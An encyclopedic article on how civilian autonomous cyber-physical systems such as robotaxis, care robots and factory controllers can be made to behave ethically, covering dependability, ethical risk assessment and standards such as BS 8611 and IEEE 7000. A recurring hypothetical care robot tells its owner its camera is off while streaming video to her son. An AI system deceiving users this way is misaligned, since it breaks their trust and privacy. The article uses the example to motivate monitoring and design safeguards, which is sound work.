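# Ethical behaviour of civilian autonomous cyber-physical systems

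## Civilian autonomous systems and what ethical behaviour means for them

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls physical equipment. Examples include cars, trains, factory robots, power grids and many medical devices. Histories of the field generally credit Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation with coining the term in 2006, according to *Cyber-Physical Systems and Internet of Things*, a survey for the US standards institute NIST by Greer, Burns and colleagues (2019). They compared 31 definitions and found them largely consistent. Together, the definitions describe physical equipment, computers with their networks, and the sensors and actuators that connect the two. Some also include the people who interact with the system.

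These components form a loop. Sensors measure something, software compares the measurement with a goal and chooses a command, actuators carry it out, and the sensors measure the result. A simple example is an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. Its sensors report the state of the line, and its controller speeds up, slows or stops the motor. A driverless car runs the same loop, with cameras and radar as sensors and steering and brakes as actuators. In a care robot, a camera may show that an elderly woman has not taken her tablets, and the software chooses whether to remind her, wait or call a relative. Unlike the pump's controller, which corrects deviations from a numerical target, the care robot's software has to weigh the woman's health against her wish to be left alone.

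### What autonomy adds

An autonomous system chooses its own actions for some period without a human approving each one. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) use nearly the same definition in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* and point out that machines with some autonomy have existed for fifty years. However, industrial robots and automated trains either worked in a segregated space (a "working envelope") or could not damage their surroundings. A driverless car operates on public streets and can damage its surroundings.

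Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2021) write in *Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems* that the designer cannot list every pair of event and system state in advance when the surroundings are open, and so cannot specify a response to each. Machine learning helps the system adapt but makes its behaviour harder to predict. Decisions about a fire or a skidding lorry must also be made within seconds. Trentesaux and Karnouskos doubt that handing control to a human at that moment is more than a transitional solution, since the human may react late or misread the situation.

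Situations that engineers have not listed can be ordinary. In November 2026 California ordered the robotaxi company Waymo off the state's freeways over an "imminent hazard". The company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Engineers can list roadworks as a category but not every arrangement of cones, lorries and workers.

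Military robotics uses much of this technology, but its central ethical question is when a machine may deliberately harm a person under the laws of war. A civilian system has no legitimate targets, so any injury it causes is a failure or an unwanted side effect. The people at risk are passengers, patients, workers and passers-by, whom ordinary law protects.

### Ethical design and ethical behaviour

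Trentesaux and Karnouskos distinguish between how ethically engineers act when they build a machine and how ethically the machine behaves in use. In a table, they consider both under two ethical theories, deontology and consequentialism. Whether an act is right depends on whether it follows a rule or duty in deontology, and on its results in consequentialism.

| | Deontology | Consequentialism |
|---|---|---|
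| **Ethical design of systems** (conduct of people) | A researcher must not design a system that discloses personal data | A researcher picks the design approach with the lowest risk of hijacking |
| **Design of ethical systems** (behaviour of the machine) | A robot must not harm a human | A robot always minimises the number of casualties |

Professional codes for engineers govern people's conduct. Khargonekar and Sampath discuss the Boeing 737 Max as an example in *A Framework for Ethics in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*. A senior Boeing engineer complained internally that the company had rejected a safety system to save money, and he believed it could have reduced risks that contributed to two fatal crashes. The complaint concerned a decision made by people, not by the aircraft's software. Trentesaux and Karnouskos treat good conduct by designers as a precondition and write about the machine's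 behaviour.

The designers' ethical choices and the machine's ethical behaviour are hard to separate in practice. Trentesaux and Karnouskos imagine a fire in a factory whose control system only sounds an alarm, although indoor location technology could guide workers and firefighters. Designers who leave out this guidance ought to justify that choice. If they include it, however, the machine may have to decide who leaves first and who waits at greater risk, an ethical problem that it would not face if it only sounded an alarm.

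### Acting by rules and choosing by outcomes

For an engineer, deontology means a set of fixed rules that the system must follow. The main attraction is legal, because investigators can compare what the system did in an accident with what the rule required. This makes the decision easier to explain and the chain of responsibility easier to trace. Charisi and colleagues add that engineers can check fixed rules before the system enters service, at least in a limited domain where they can predict the context.

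Rules are inadequate when none covers the situation or when two apply and conflict. Trentesaux and Karnouskos note how hard it is to prove that neither will ever happen. A rule can also leave a decision open without its writer noticing. For example, "Emergency stop in case of fire" doesn't settle whether an autonomous train should stop on a high bridge or inside a tunnel. The words in a rule also need interpreting, so a programmer who implements a term like "harm" has to commit to one reading of it, as Charisi and colleagues point out.

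Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot from injuring a human or, through inaction, letting a human come to harm. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor argues that a household robot that followed this law literally might have to leave its owner and roam the world preventing harm, or obstruct her plans because most plans carry some risk.

A consequentialist machine predicts the results of each available action, scores them and takes the action with the best score. It can rank its options in unforeseen situations without a rule written for them, provided that it can predict the results, which is a demanding condition. Someone also has to decide what to count and how far ahead to look (seconds, days or years). Trentesaux and Karnouskos use the term "myopia" for the limits that any chosen horizon of time and data imposes. They add that society may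 reject the chosen action or experts may be unable to explain it, which makes legal responsibility hard to establish.

Scoring a system by lives saved does not seem trivial, though it has been described that way. A count of casualties leaves out who dies and whether the system moved the danger from one group of people to another.

Practitioners disagree about which approach is easier to build. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, the builder of one such robot finds consequentialist ethics practical to implement and rule-based ethics much harder even to think about. Charisi and colleagues report that constraining the system with rules is the most frequent method among those based on explicit logic. Both can be right, because a robot that can simulate its small world accurately can predict outcomes with little effort, while a railway already has an extensive rulebook. Trentesaux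 and Karnouskos combine the two approaches, applying rules first and comparing outcomes where the rules leave several options or none.

Neither theory gives a machine common sense. Charisi and colleagues cite the Cake or Death problem, in which an artificial agent is unsure whether the ethical act is to kill people or to bake them a cake. Humans need no moral theory to answer this, but a machine can answer it only if someone has built in the answer or given the machine a way to learn it. Which judgements of this kind a given machine needs is still an open question.

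### How much of an ethical agent the machine must be

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. The weakest, the ethical impact agent, is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The other three matter more for engineering:

- An **implicit ethical agent** has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and a cockpit device that warns pilots when they are near the ground.
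- An **explicit ethical agent** processes ethical information about varied situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict.
- A **full ethical agent** can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. A normal adult human is the standard case.

The methods in use for civilian systems need only implicit and explicit agents. A speed limiter is an implicit agent, and a component that weighs predicted harms before the machine moves is at least a candidate for an explicit one. Moor defends stopping at explicit agents by comparing them to chess programs, which can play well without being conscious if they get adequate information and process it well. Full agency would matter more for blame, and therefore for responsibility gaps, where harm occurs and no person can fairly be held responsible.

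Moor concedes that the line between implicit and explicit ethical agents may be a matter of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, try to sharpen it from an outside observer's viewpoint. On their account, an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate that expectation. An observer can call an agent explicit only if the observer has a theory that identifies the ethical actions and partly predicts what the agent does, but cannot guarantee that the agent will always choose one of those actions.

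Their example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. If the maker can prove that the robot will never push the child down the stairs, the robot is an implicit agent. If the maker has no such proof, but the robot predicts the consequences of its moves and generally avoids those that would push the child down the stairs, it is an explicit agent, and after an accident people can reasonably ask whether it had a good excuse. By this test, some well-known research systems are only implicit agents, including roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which restricts a robot's actions to those its rules permit.

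Awkwardly, the test puts a machine in a lower class if engineers can guarantee its behaviour, even though safety engineers want such guarantees. A robot could also change class with no change to its code, because engineers had learned to predict it better. The proposal's treatment of evidence is more useful. Engineers try to show that an implicit agent never behaves in certain ways, but for an explicit agent they can at most show that it always takes certain considerations into account.

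### Whose expectations, and the behaviour of what

Trentesaux and Karnouskos define a system as behaving ethically if the emergent behaviour of the whole system accords with the "ethical expectations expressed by all the stakeholders involved or impacted by its activities". Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also define ethical behaviour by expectations, and they leave aside whether philosophy can justify those expectations. This approach suits engineers, who can collect expectations but are unlikely to resolve questions of moral philosophy in the time a project allows.

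The word "all" causes the first difficulty. Suppose the woman with the care robot wants nobody to know that she skipped her tablets, and her daughter wants to know at once. No action satisfies both, so on a literal reading the robot cannot behave ethically. Trentesaux and Karnouskos see the problem and ask for either a consensus or a hierarchy, with the law above personal religious preferences in a secular society. A hierarchy helps where a law exists, but it is less useful for deciding whether to tell the daughter about the tablets.

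The word "expressed" is also a problem, because infants, people with advanced dementia and pedestrians who have never heard of the system express no expectations of it. Charisi and colleagues name designers, users and regulators as the groups whose motives a machine has to serve, so pedestrians are represented only through the regulator. Some expectations are also bad, such as an employer's wish to log every toilet break. A more defensible definition of ethical behaviour is conduct of the system that meets the justified moral expectations of those it affects. This excludes the employer's wish only if someone can show why it is unjustified, and whose expectations count remains in dispute.

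The definition is stronger on its other main point, that the behaviour of the whole is what matters. Trentesaux and Karnouskos say that if every part behaves well, the whole will probably behave well too, but that this is not guaranteed.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote human for confirmation first, a check Waymo introduced out of caution when it began deploying the cars. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that answers were delayed, which added to the congestion. At 5:46 that evening, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire,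 according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

This is an imperfect example of well-behaved parts, because a car that stops in a live traffic lane to wait for an answer is not behaving well even on its own. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the standard for automated driving should address such stops (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). One stopped car is a nuisance, but a group of them can delay a fire engine. Smith observed that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each vehicle as independent. He also suspects, without inside knowledge, that poor queueing of the cars' requests made the delays worse.

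The remedies mostly involve the fleet and its operator. Waymo said it would send its cars information about regional outages. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The following July, the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars during Fourth of July celebrations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

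### Why safety is not enough

Suppose the care robot moves slowly, never bumps into its owner, and tells her that its camera is off while it streams video to her son. It would pass an assessment that covers only physical harm, but it has deceived her and spied on her in her home. Trentesaux and Karnouskos therefore treat safety as one element of ethical behaviour, alongside privacy, trustworthiness, politeness and accountability, and cite Trentesaux and Rault (2017) for this wider view.

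These elements can conflict. Trentesaux and Karnouskos list ethical behaviours that a factory system could have, and several depend on observing staff closely. The system would alert managers when a person's temperature passes 39 °C, tell a team leader when a worker makes too many non-ergonomic movements, and call a security guard when two workers shout, run or fight. They acknowledge the paradox that acting ethically may require detailed monitoring, which puts privacy at risk. A worker might welcome the guidance during a fire that such tracking makes possible and still object to her team leader receiving reports on how she bends.

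## Ethics as an addition to dependability, and the proposals for a research field

Dependability is the engineering discipline of building systems that people must rely on. In 2017 Damien Trentesaux and Raphaël Rault proposed adding a new dimension to it, ethicality. An extra dimension would clearly be useful, because a check for physical harm would miss the care robot that lies about its camera. Whether ethicality can catch such cases depends largely on how dependability engineers define a failure.

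### The standard account of dependability

The vocabulary goes back to a joint committee that two professional bodies formed in 1980. Jean-Claude Laprie, a French computer scientist, wrote an early synthesis in 1985, and the fullest statement came in 2004 from Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They define dependability as the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust, and they give it five attributes:

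- **Availability**: the system is ready to deliver correct service.
- **Reliability**: it goes on delivering correct service.
- **Safety**: it has no catastrophic consequences for users or the environment.
- **Integrity**: nobody and nothing alters it improperly.
- **Maintainability**: people can repair and modify it.

Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality, which means that nobody discloses information without authorization. Since every real system fails sometimes, Avizienis and colleagues also define a dependable system as one that avoids failures more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

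A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the presumed cause of an error. Suppose a programmer of the care robot forgets to account for summer time. This mistake is a fault that lies dormant all winter. When the clocks change, the robot's clock is an hour slow, which is an error, though harmless until something depends on the clock. The next morning the robot gives its eight o'clock tablet reminder at nine, which is a failure. If the daughter's phone app reads the robot's log, the robot's failure becomes an external fault for the app, which may wrongly report a missed dose.

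Avizienis and colleagues count some human decisions as faults. One of their classes covers faults that developers introduce deliberately but without malice, often to save money or preserve performance, and that people tend to recognise as faults only after something has gone wrong. If the Boeing engineer's complaint about the rejected safety system was right, the rejection belongs in this class. The framework therefore covered some bad conduct by designers before anyone proposed ethicality.

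Engineers deal with faults in four ways. Prevention keeps faults out of the system through design rules and a well-run development process. Tolerance stops a fault from causing a failure, usually by detecting the error and recovering from it. Removal finds faults by checking and testing, then corrects them. Forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what they are likely to cause. All four are imperfect, and Avizienis and colleagues recommend using them together.

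### The case for ethicality

*Ethical Behaviour of Autonomous Non-Military Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Trentesaux and Rault, starts from the problem that industry uses few of these systems, although researchers study them widely. One reason they give is that nobody can yet guarantee that a system will behave safely when it learns and when its parts cooperate in complex ways. The systems will also work among people, which makes their ethical behaviour a practical concern. Trentesaux and Rault complain that science had left the subject to novels and films, although autonomous road vehicles had already injured people and the European Parliament had begun work on civil law for learning robots. They identify new research fields and illustrate the proposal with an autonomous train.

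The complaint about science is too sweeping, because researchers had been working on ethical robots for more than a decade. Trentesaux and Rault (2017) are more careful in *Designing Ethical Cyber-Physical Industrial Systems*, where they find that the literature deals mainly with robotics and that little of it covers industrial systems. They also offer recommendations for researchers, partly because a researcher might share responsibility for an accident.

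*Ethical stakes of Industry 4.0* (Trentesaux and Caillaud, 2020) credits Trentesaux and Rault with a list of what ethicality could require of industrial systems: trustworthiness (including explicable AI), safety, security, altruism, accountability and equitability. Altruism and equitability are new, but much of the list overlaps with the older framework, which already includes safety and security. Avizienis and colleagues also list accountability as a secondary attribute, although for them it only means keeping a reliable record of who performed an operation.

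The definition of service provides a better argument for the extension. Avizienis and colleagues define service as the system's behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user as someone or something that receives the service. A pedestrian receives no service from a passing robotaxi, so she is part of its environment. Of the five attributes, only safety covers the environment, and only for catastrophic consequences. If the car films her or makes her wait in the rain while it serves its passenger, it is no less dependable by any of the five attributes.

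### The four means applied to ethics

Preventing ethical faults would begin before design, with a search for ethical hazards. Trentesaux and Caillaud also mention charters that designers sign, a kind of Hippocratic oath, and products designed to ask for a person's attention only when necessary. Dependability engineers go further and record faults in finished products so that they can change the process that produced those faults. Doing the same for ethics would require a shared record of deceptions and intrusions as well as crashes. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) suggest shared repositories of requirements for each class of application. These would help, but they wouldn't record what went wrong in use.

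Tolerance would mean catching an ethical error inside the machine before it affects anyone. If the care robot plans to stream video while telling its owner that the camera is off, a monitor could detect the plan and block it. Trentesaux and Caillaud give the example of a production machine that can shut itself down if it determines that a decision would harm people.

However, some standard dependability techniques transfer badly to ethics. Rollback returns a computer to an earlier saved state, but it can't make the son forget a video he has watched. Redundancy works best when the duplicate channels fail independently, and two teams that write separate ethical monitors may overlook the same ethical problem. Shutting down is safe only where a stationary machine harms nobody, which was not true of the Waymo car in front of the fire truck.

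During fault removal, testers have to decide whether an observed output is right, which Avizienis and colleagues call the oracle problem. For a software fault, the specification usually provides the answer. But a tester who watches the care robot talk its owner into taking her tablets has to decide whether it persuaded her or pressured her, and two competent testers may disagree. Tools can check a design against precise rules for the expected behaviour, but whoever writes those rules then has to make that judgement.

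The qualitative half of forecasting, in which engineers identify and rank the ways a system can fail, carries over easily to ethicality. The quantitative half needs probabilities, and it is hard to say what rate of deceptions per thousand hours would be acceptable, or how to estimate that rate. Some existing attributes have a similar problem. Avizienis and colleagues admitted in 2004 that probability theory offered no widely accepted basis for evaluating security against intentional attack, for example. In such cases assessors concentrate on the development process, and sometimes grade the methods developers used and how well they applied them. Assessment of ethicality would probably have to start the same way.

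### When people dispute the correct service

All four means depend on someone being able to tell correct service from incorrect service. People often disagree about which behaviour is ethical, and this seems the most serious objection to treating ethicality as one more attribute of dependability.

Dependability engineers have some experience of the problem. Avizienis and colleagues judge failure against what a system is intended to do, which may differ from its written specification. A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail, and they concede that failures "can be subjective and disputable". In an ordinary engineering dispute, though, the parties tend to want the same thing and discover that the specification was wrong, as with the late tablet reminder, which nobody defends once its cause is known.

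*Ethics and the Safety of Autonomous Systems* gives the example of an autonomous car that positions itself in its lane closer to a small car than to a truck. Human drivers typically do the same, and the position reduces the risk to the autonomous car. Its passengers would probably call this correct service, while the people in the small car might call it a failure. More testing wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because both groups can agree on what the car did.

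The taxonomy's term "inconsistent failure", a failure that different users perceive differently, does not fit ethical disagreement about an autonomous car. In an inconsistent failure, a faulty sensor might send one temperature to one computer and a different temperature to another, and comparing the two readings would expose the fault. The people around the car all observe the same manoeuvre but differ in how they value it, so comparing their observations would not expose a fault.

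One reply is that stakeholders can agree on a specification and engineers can then measure failures against it. Stakeholders already negotiate dependability targets this way. The contract for AAS, a planned US air traffic control system, at first allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, and a new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes, a hundred times as much. Both figures show what the parties agreed to accept, not how much outage is right. Calinescu and colleagues propose a similar approach to ethical norms, in which ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users would together settle the rules for a particular machine.

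The reply is good enough to let engineering work begin, but it leaves many questions open. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that different interpretations of a value may make consensus impossible. They would then allow the project to be cancelled, which they count as a positive outcome because it prevents the deployment of a system that could violate norms. That judgement seems hasty. If a care robot is cancelled because the experts could not agree about its camera, a woman who would have accepted the camera loses the help, and she may have had no part in the discussion.

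Agreement can also come too early. Calinescu and colleagues point out that an individual user's preferences may remain unknown until the machine is in her home, and that no established test shows when a set of rules is sufficient. The agreed rules may also be wrong. If a factory's managers and their supplier agreed to log every toilet break, a system that did so flawlessly would have no recorded failures. Ethicality measured this way is conformity with an agreement, and its moral worth depends on who took part and whether they could refuse.

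### Who should study the subject, and what they have produced

Two fields older than ethicality divide the subject between them, with one roughly covering the conduct of people and the other the behaviour of machines. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio introduced the word "roboethics" in 2002, and the first international symposium on roboethics met in Sanremo in 2004. Roboethics deals mainly with the people who design, make and use robots, and it brings roboticists together with philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. An early product was a 2006 roadmap for the European robotics network EURON.

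Machine ethics is the study of how a machine itself could take ethical considerations into account. The field began publicly with a 2005 symposium of the American AI association AAAI. Its researchers are mostly computer scientists and philosophers, and they have built working programs. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, trace one line of work from Arkin's ethical governor, designed for lethal military systems, to the consequence engine of Alan Winfield and colleagues, which simulates the outcomes of candidate actions. Louise Dennis and colleagues then applied formal verification to this kind of ethical decision-making. In 2020, Trentesaux and Caillaud knew of no direct or indirect application of machine ethics in Industry 4.0, the label for highly connected and increasingly autonomous manufacturing.

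Engineers' attitudes partly explain why researchers and industrialists treat ethics as an add-on. In *Ethical Behaviour Aspects of Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems*, Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2020) identify five reasons for their reluctance to address it, including the beliefs that safety studies are sufficient and that ethics is not an engineer's problem. They want engineers to address ethics in every phase of a system's life, from design to maintenance, and support this with a railway case study. They argue for a programme but do not provide a method. They later designed the controller that combines rules with a comparison of outcomes, and illustrated it with fires on a train and in a plant.

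Trentesaux and Caillaud would draw on the existing fields of systems engineering and safety studies, human-machine systems, robotics, and computer science. Their most practical suggestion is an "ethical filter", in which researchers review existing work and ask whether it raises ethical stakes.

By 2022 the proposal had a new name, "ethics engineering". In *The emergence of ethics engineering in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Leitão and Karnouskos searched the Scopus database for English-language papers on ethics together with artificial intelligence, cyber-physical systems or intelligent systems. Of the 3,815 papers they found, only 68 (about 1.8%) dealt with ethics in industrial cyber-physical systems. This supports the claim of neglect, but the figure partly reflects the search terms, which did not include "robot" or "machine ethics".

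Leitão and Karnouskos want interdisciplinary teams to study five areas: cultural context, explainable behaviour, autonomy and emergence, data governance, and conscience and user acceptance. They list fifteen actions with an estimated difficulty and priority for each. Eleven have high priority and none has low, so the list is little help to a funder deciding where to start. Oddly, they give only medium priority to the emergence of behaviour from many interacting parts, which should be near the top if ethical behaviour is a property of the whole system. They did not build or test any method.

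The March 2026 agenda of Calinescu and colleagues is narrower and is backed by more existing work. They want researchers to study how a team can turn principles such as privacy into rules that a tool can check, and they want engineers, lawyers, regulators and domain experts to receive some training in each other's subjects. Software already exists for this work, including the toolkits SLEEC-TK and LEGOS-SLEEC, which find conflicts and other defects in a set of rules. The running example is a prototype care robot. Calinescu and colleagues describe their approach as the only way to make an agent act as a human moral agent following the same norms would. One worked example doesn't establish that, and machine ethics includes other approaches to the same goal.

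*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a June 2026 report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, comes from a different part of computer science. It grew out of a five-day workshop in June 2024, whose 30 participants came mainly from the formal methods community and the community working on software agents and robots. They want to study verification, real-world engineering and software architectures, and the main products are a catalogue of challenges and a roadmap. Farrell and colleagues observe that academics already know how to tackle some of the challenges, but that the techniques have not become regular practice.

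Ethics has a small place in this roadmap's source material. One of the eleven case studies that guided the workshop concerns "moral traffic agents", vehicles meant to resolve conflicts involving ambiguous rules and competing goals, and lists morality as a property to verify alongside safety and fairness. Others deal with space debris, mine inspection and underwater pipelines, where the main concern is whether the machine works. Ethicality may be better studied alongside such problems than in a field of its own, since the people working on them would have to verify it, but they could also treat it as one more requirement for somebody else to supply.

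### A mathematical conscience

Batzorig and colleagues published the most literal attempt to put ethics into the mathematics of dependability in May 2026. Each norm *i* gets a function φᵢ, which is zero or positive when an action respects the norm and negative when the action violates it. The size of a negative value gives the severity, and αᵢ is the norm's weight. The total deviation is

Ψ = Σ αᵢ · max(0, −φᵢ)

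A "mechanical conscience" is a filter between the controller and the motors. The controller proposes an action u₀, and the filter chooses the action u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + η · Ψ

The first term keeps the machine close to what it was going to do, and η sets the weight of violations. The sum of deviations over time, with later ones discounted, is called "mechanical guilt".

Batzorig and colleagues prove three propositions. First, if every norm has a positive weight, deviation is zero exactly when the action respects every norm. Second, an action that minimises deviation exists under mild conditions. Third, if a controller maximises task reward minus a penalty on deviation, a larger penalty never increases the expected guilt.

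None of these ensures that the filtered action is acceptable. Suppose a robot plans to pass a person at 1 metre per second and the norm allows at most 0.5, with φ equal to 0.5 minus the speed and a weight of 1. With η = 0.4, the filter reduces the speed to 0.8, which still breaks the norm. The filter reduces it to 0.5 only if η is at least 1.

A more ambitious concept, "resonant dependability", refers to lasting trust between people and machines. Its formal condition is that expected guilt tends to zero as operation continues. But guilt is a running total of quantities that can't be negative, so it never falls, and only a system expected never to violate a norm could satisfy the condition as written.

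The tests were small simulations. In the main one, four agents crossed a shared space towards private goals for 200 episodes. Without regulation, they came too close to one another in 18.7% of time steps. A filter that contained only each agent's own norms reduced this to 17.9%, and adding norms for pairs of agents reduced it to 3.1%, while task completion fell from 96.4% to 92.2%. The first filter hardly helped because it did not contain the norm about distance. Batzorig and colleagues did not compare their filter with the best existing methods or run it on a physical robot. They simulated norms about distance, position, control effort and deadlock, all of which are easy to write as functions. They acknowledge that real norms may be implicit or contested, but do not say how to write φ for those.

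## Finding ethical hazards before the system is designed

Designers can write a norm only for a harm they have thought of, and a filter without the relevant norm does little good, as in the simulation by Batzorig and colleagues. Ethical risk assessment is a procedure for finding such gaps early. It extends the risk assessment that engineers already carry out for machinery and medical devices, so that it covers harms like deception as well as injury. A team works through five steps:

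1. List the people the system affects, including those who never chose to use it.
2. List the hazards, meaning the ways in which the system could harm them.
3. Judge how likely each harm is and how severe it would be.
4. Choose a mitigation, which may be a design change, a safeguard, a warning or the removal of a function.
5. Decide how to check that the mitigation works.

The team repeats the steps as the design changes and as users try out prototypes.

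### The British standard

ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, covers hazards such as those from battery charging and robot motion but no ethical hazards, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). BS 8611, a guide from the British Standards Institution, covers ethical hazards. *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) describes its 2016 edition as almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics.

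BS 8611 defines an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and an ethical hazard as a potential source of such harm. It defines ethical risk as the probability of ethical harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The definition of risk is a little odd, because safety engineers normally rate the severity of the harm rather than of the exposure.

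The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards under four headings: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. It suggests mitigations for each hazard and ways to check them, from software verification to legal assessment and user trials. Its general test, according to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), is that a robot should pose no higher ethical risk than a human operator performing the same action. This test works for a robot that reminds someone to take their tablets, because a visiting nurse could do the same. It is less useful where there is no human to compare with, and Menon and Alexander point out in *Ethics and the Safety of Autonomous Systems* that companion robots may mainly serve people who have no human carer.

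BSI's committee page, *AMT/10/1*, dates the current edition, BS 8611:2023, to 27 March 2023 and lists the 2016 edition as withdrawn the same day. According to BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), the revision updated Table 1, Clause 5 and Clause 7 to help users identify ethical risks. In the 2016 edition, these covered example hazards, ethical guidelines and verification, respectively. The standard is still guidance, and manufacturers could not claim compliance with the first edition. BSI's proposal for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, warned that the listed mitigations may not be sufficient in every scenario.

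### A worked assessment of a robot toy

Winfield and Winkle applied the 2016 edition to RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear. It recognises a child's face, tells stories, sings and crawls, and it has a child-minder function that lets parents watch, listen and speak through it. They identified 13 hazards, rated each high, medium or low, and proposed a mitigation for each. For example, a child might come to believe that the bear has feelings for her, so its chatbot should avoid phrases like "I like you". If she plays with it obsessively, the bear could limit the sessions by announcing that it needs to sleep.

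The child-minder function posed two high risks. A child who can't tell when her parents are listening may confide something she wants to keep from them. Winfield and Winkle suggested using the parents' own voices to make it obvious when they are listening. Parents may also come to rely on a toy to look after their child. Winfield and Winkle considered this risk so serious that they recommended removing the function, which would also deal with the first risk.

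The ratings cover only how likely each risk is. Weak security and over-reliance by parents are both rated "high", yet weak security leads to adding encryption, while over-reliance leads to removing a main feature. The difference must lie in severity or in how well the available mitigations work, and the tables record neither. A severity column would help, as long as the team can judge how severe each risk is.

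### The care robot

The care robot affects the woman who lives with it, her son and daughter, her nurse, and friends who visit. A team looking for hazards can draw on a large literature. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 248 publications and found at least 60 broad ethical aspects, some of them benefits. Many aspects involve both benefits and harms. For instance, a robot can make an older person less dependent on other people but more dependent on technology, and it may intrude on her privacy less than a human carer does.

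The table below is an invented assessment of five hazards. A real team would base its ratings on trials and on conversations with the people affected.

| Hazard | Possible harm | Likelihood | Severity | Mitigation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | She believes the camera is off while it streams to her son | Medium | High | A shutter that covers the lens and cuts its power | Testers close the shutter and try to get a picture |
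| Over-reliance | She stops keeping track of her tablets, and nobody notices a missed reminder | High | High | A weekly pill box, and an alert if the robot fails | A nurse supervises a day without the robot |
| Privacy | The robot films her nurse and friends, who never agreed to it | High | Medium | The robot processes images itself and deletes them | Engineers inspect its storage and network traffic |
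| Physical harm | She trips over the robot at night | Medium | High | A light, a sound and a parking place away from her path | Trials in a dark, furnished flat |
| Loss of dignity | The robot reminds her about incontinence tablets in front of guests | Medium | No agreed scale | A silent reminder when she has company | Interviews with her and other users |

The tripping hazard also appears in the RoboTed assessment, where the mitigation is a crawling sound. The sound may not be enough for an elderly woman with poor hearing, so the care robot also has a light.

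### Where scoring breaks down

Many teams turn such ratings into numbers, multiply likelihood by severity and deal with the highest scores first. Suppose a team rates tripping 2 out of 5 for likelihood and 4 for severity, which gives a score of 8. It rates the embarrassing reminder 4 for likelihood. If the team gives the loss of dignity a severity of 1, the reminder scores 4 and tripping comes first. If it chooses 3, the reminder scores 12 and the order reverses. Doctors can describe the severity of a broken hip in terms that most people accept, but the team has no comparable basis for choosing between 1 and 3. One woman might laugh off the same reminder that leads another to stop inviting friends.

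Other psychological harms have the same problem. Winfield and Winkle note that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as over-trusting, and that the risk may differ between cultures. McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023), in *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, write that mental and physical harms are measured quite differently, so it is doubtful that they can be added together, even where each has its own scale. Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione (2021), in *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design*, independently ranked ethical requirements for several types of robot, and their rankings differed. They also list the lack of a common view as the main challenge for dignity.

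It seems better to describe the severity of such harms in words, and to record who gave the description and who disagreed. A team can still act without a number. For example, the silent reminder takes little effort, so the team doesn't need to work out exactly how bad the embarrassment would be.

### What IEEE 7000 adds

A list of hazards shows a team what to avoid but helps less in finding out what people want from a machine. The IEEE 7000 standard (IEEE, 2021) sets out a process for eliciting values, ranking them and tracing them into the design. ISO (2022) adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

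Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe three questions that the project team and a broad group of stakeholders answer. Each comes from a moral theory:

- **Utilitarianism**: which values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale?
- **Virtue ethics**: what would it do to the character of those affected in the long term?
- **Duty ethics**: which of the team's own principles does it affect that they think society should preserve?

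For the care robot, the second question might reveal that the daughter would get used to checking an app instead of visiting. A search for malfunctions could easily miss this, because the robot would be working perfectly.

A "value lead", who knows both ethics and engineering, guides the discussion and keeps existing lists of principles from steering it. Spiekermann and Winkler illustrate the risk of such steering with students who studied a location-tracking system for elderly customers of a fashion shop. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy as the main issue. A second group, which had not read the list, talked to customers in the shop and found that they mostly wanted help from staff. Because the groups differed both in reading the list and in talking to customers, the exercise can't show how much the list mattered, but it is still a good argument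 for visiting the shop.

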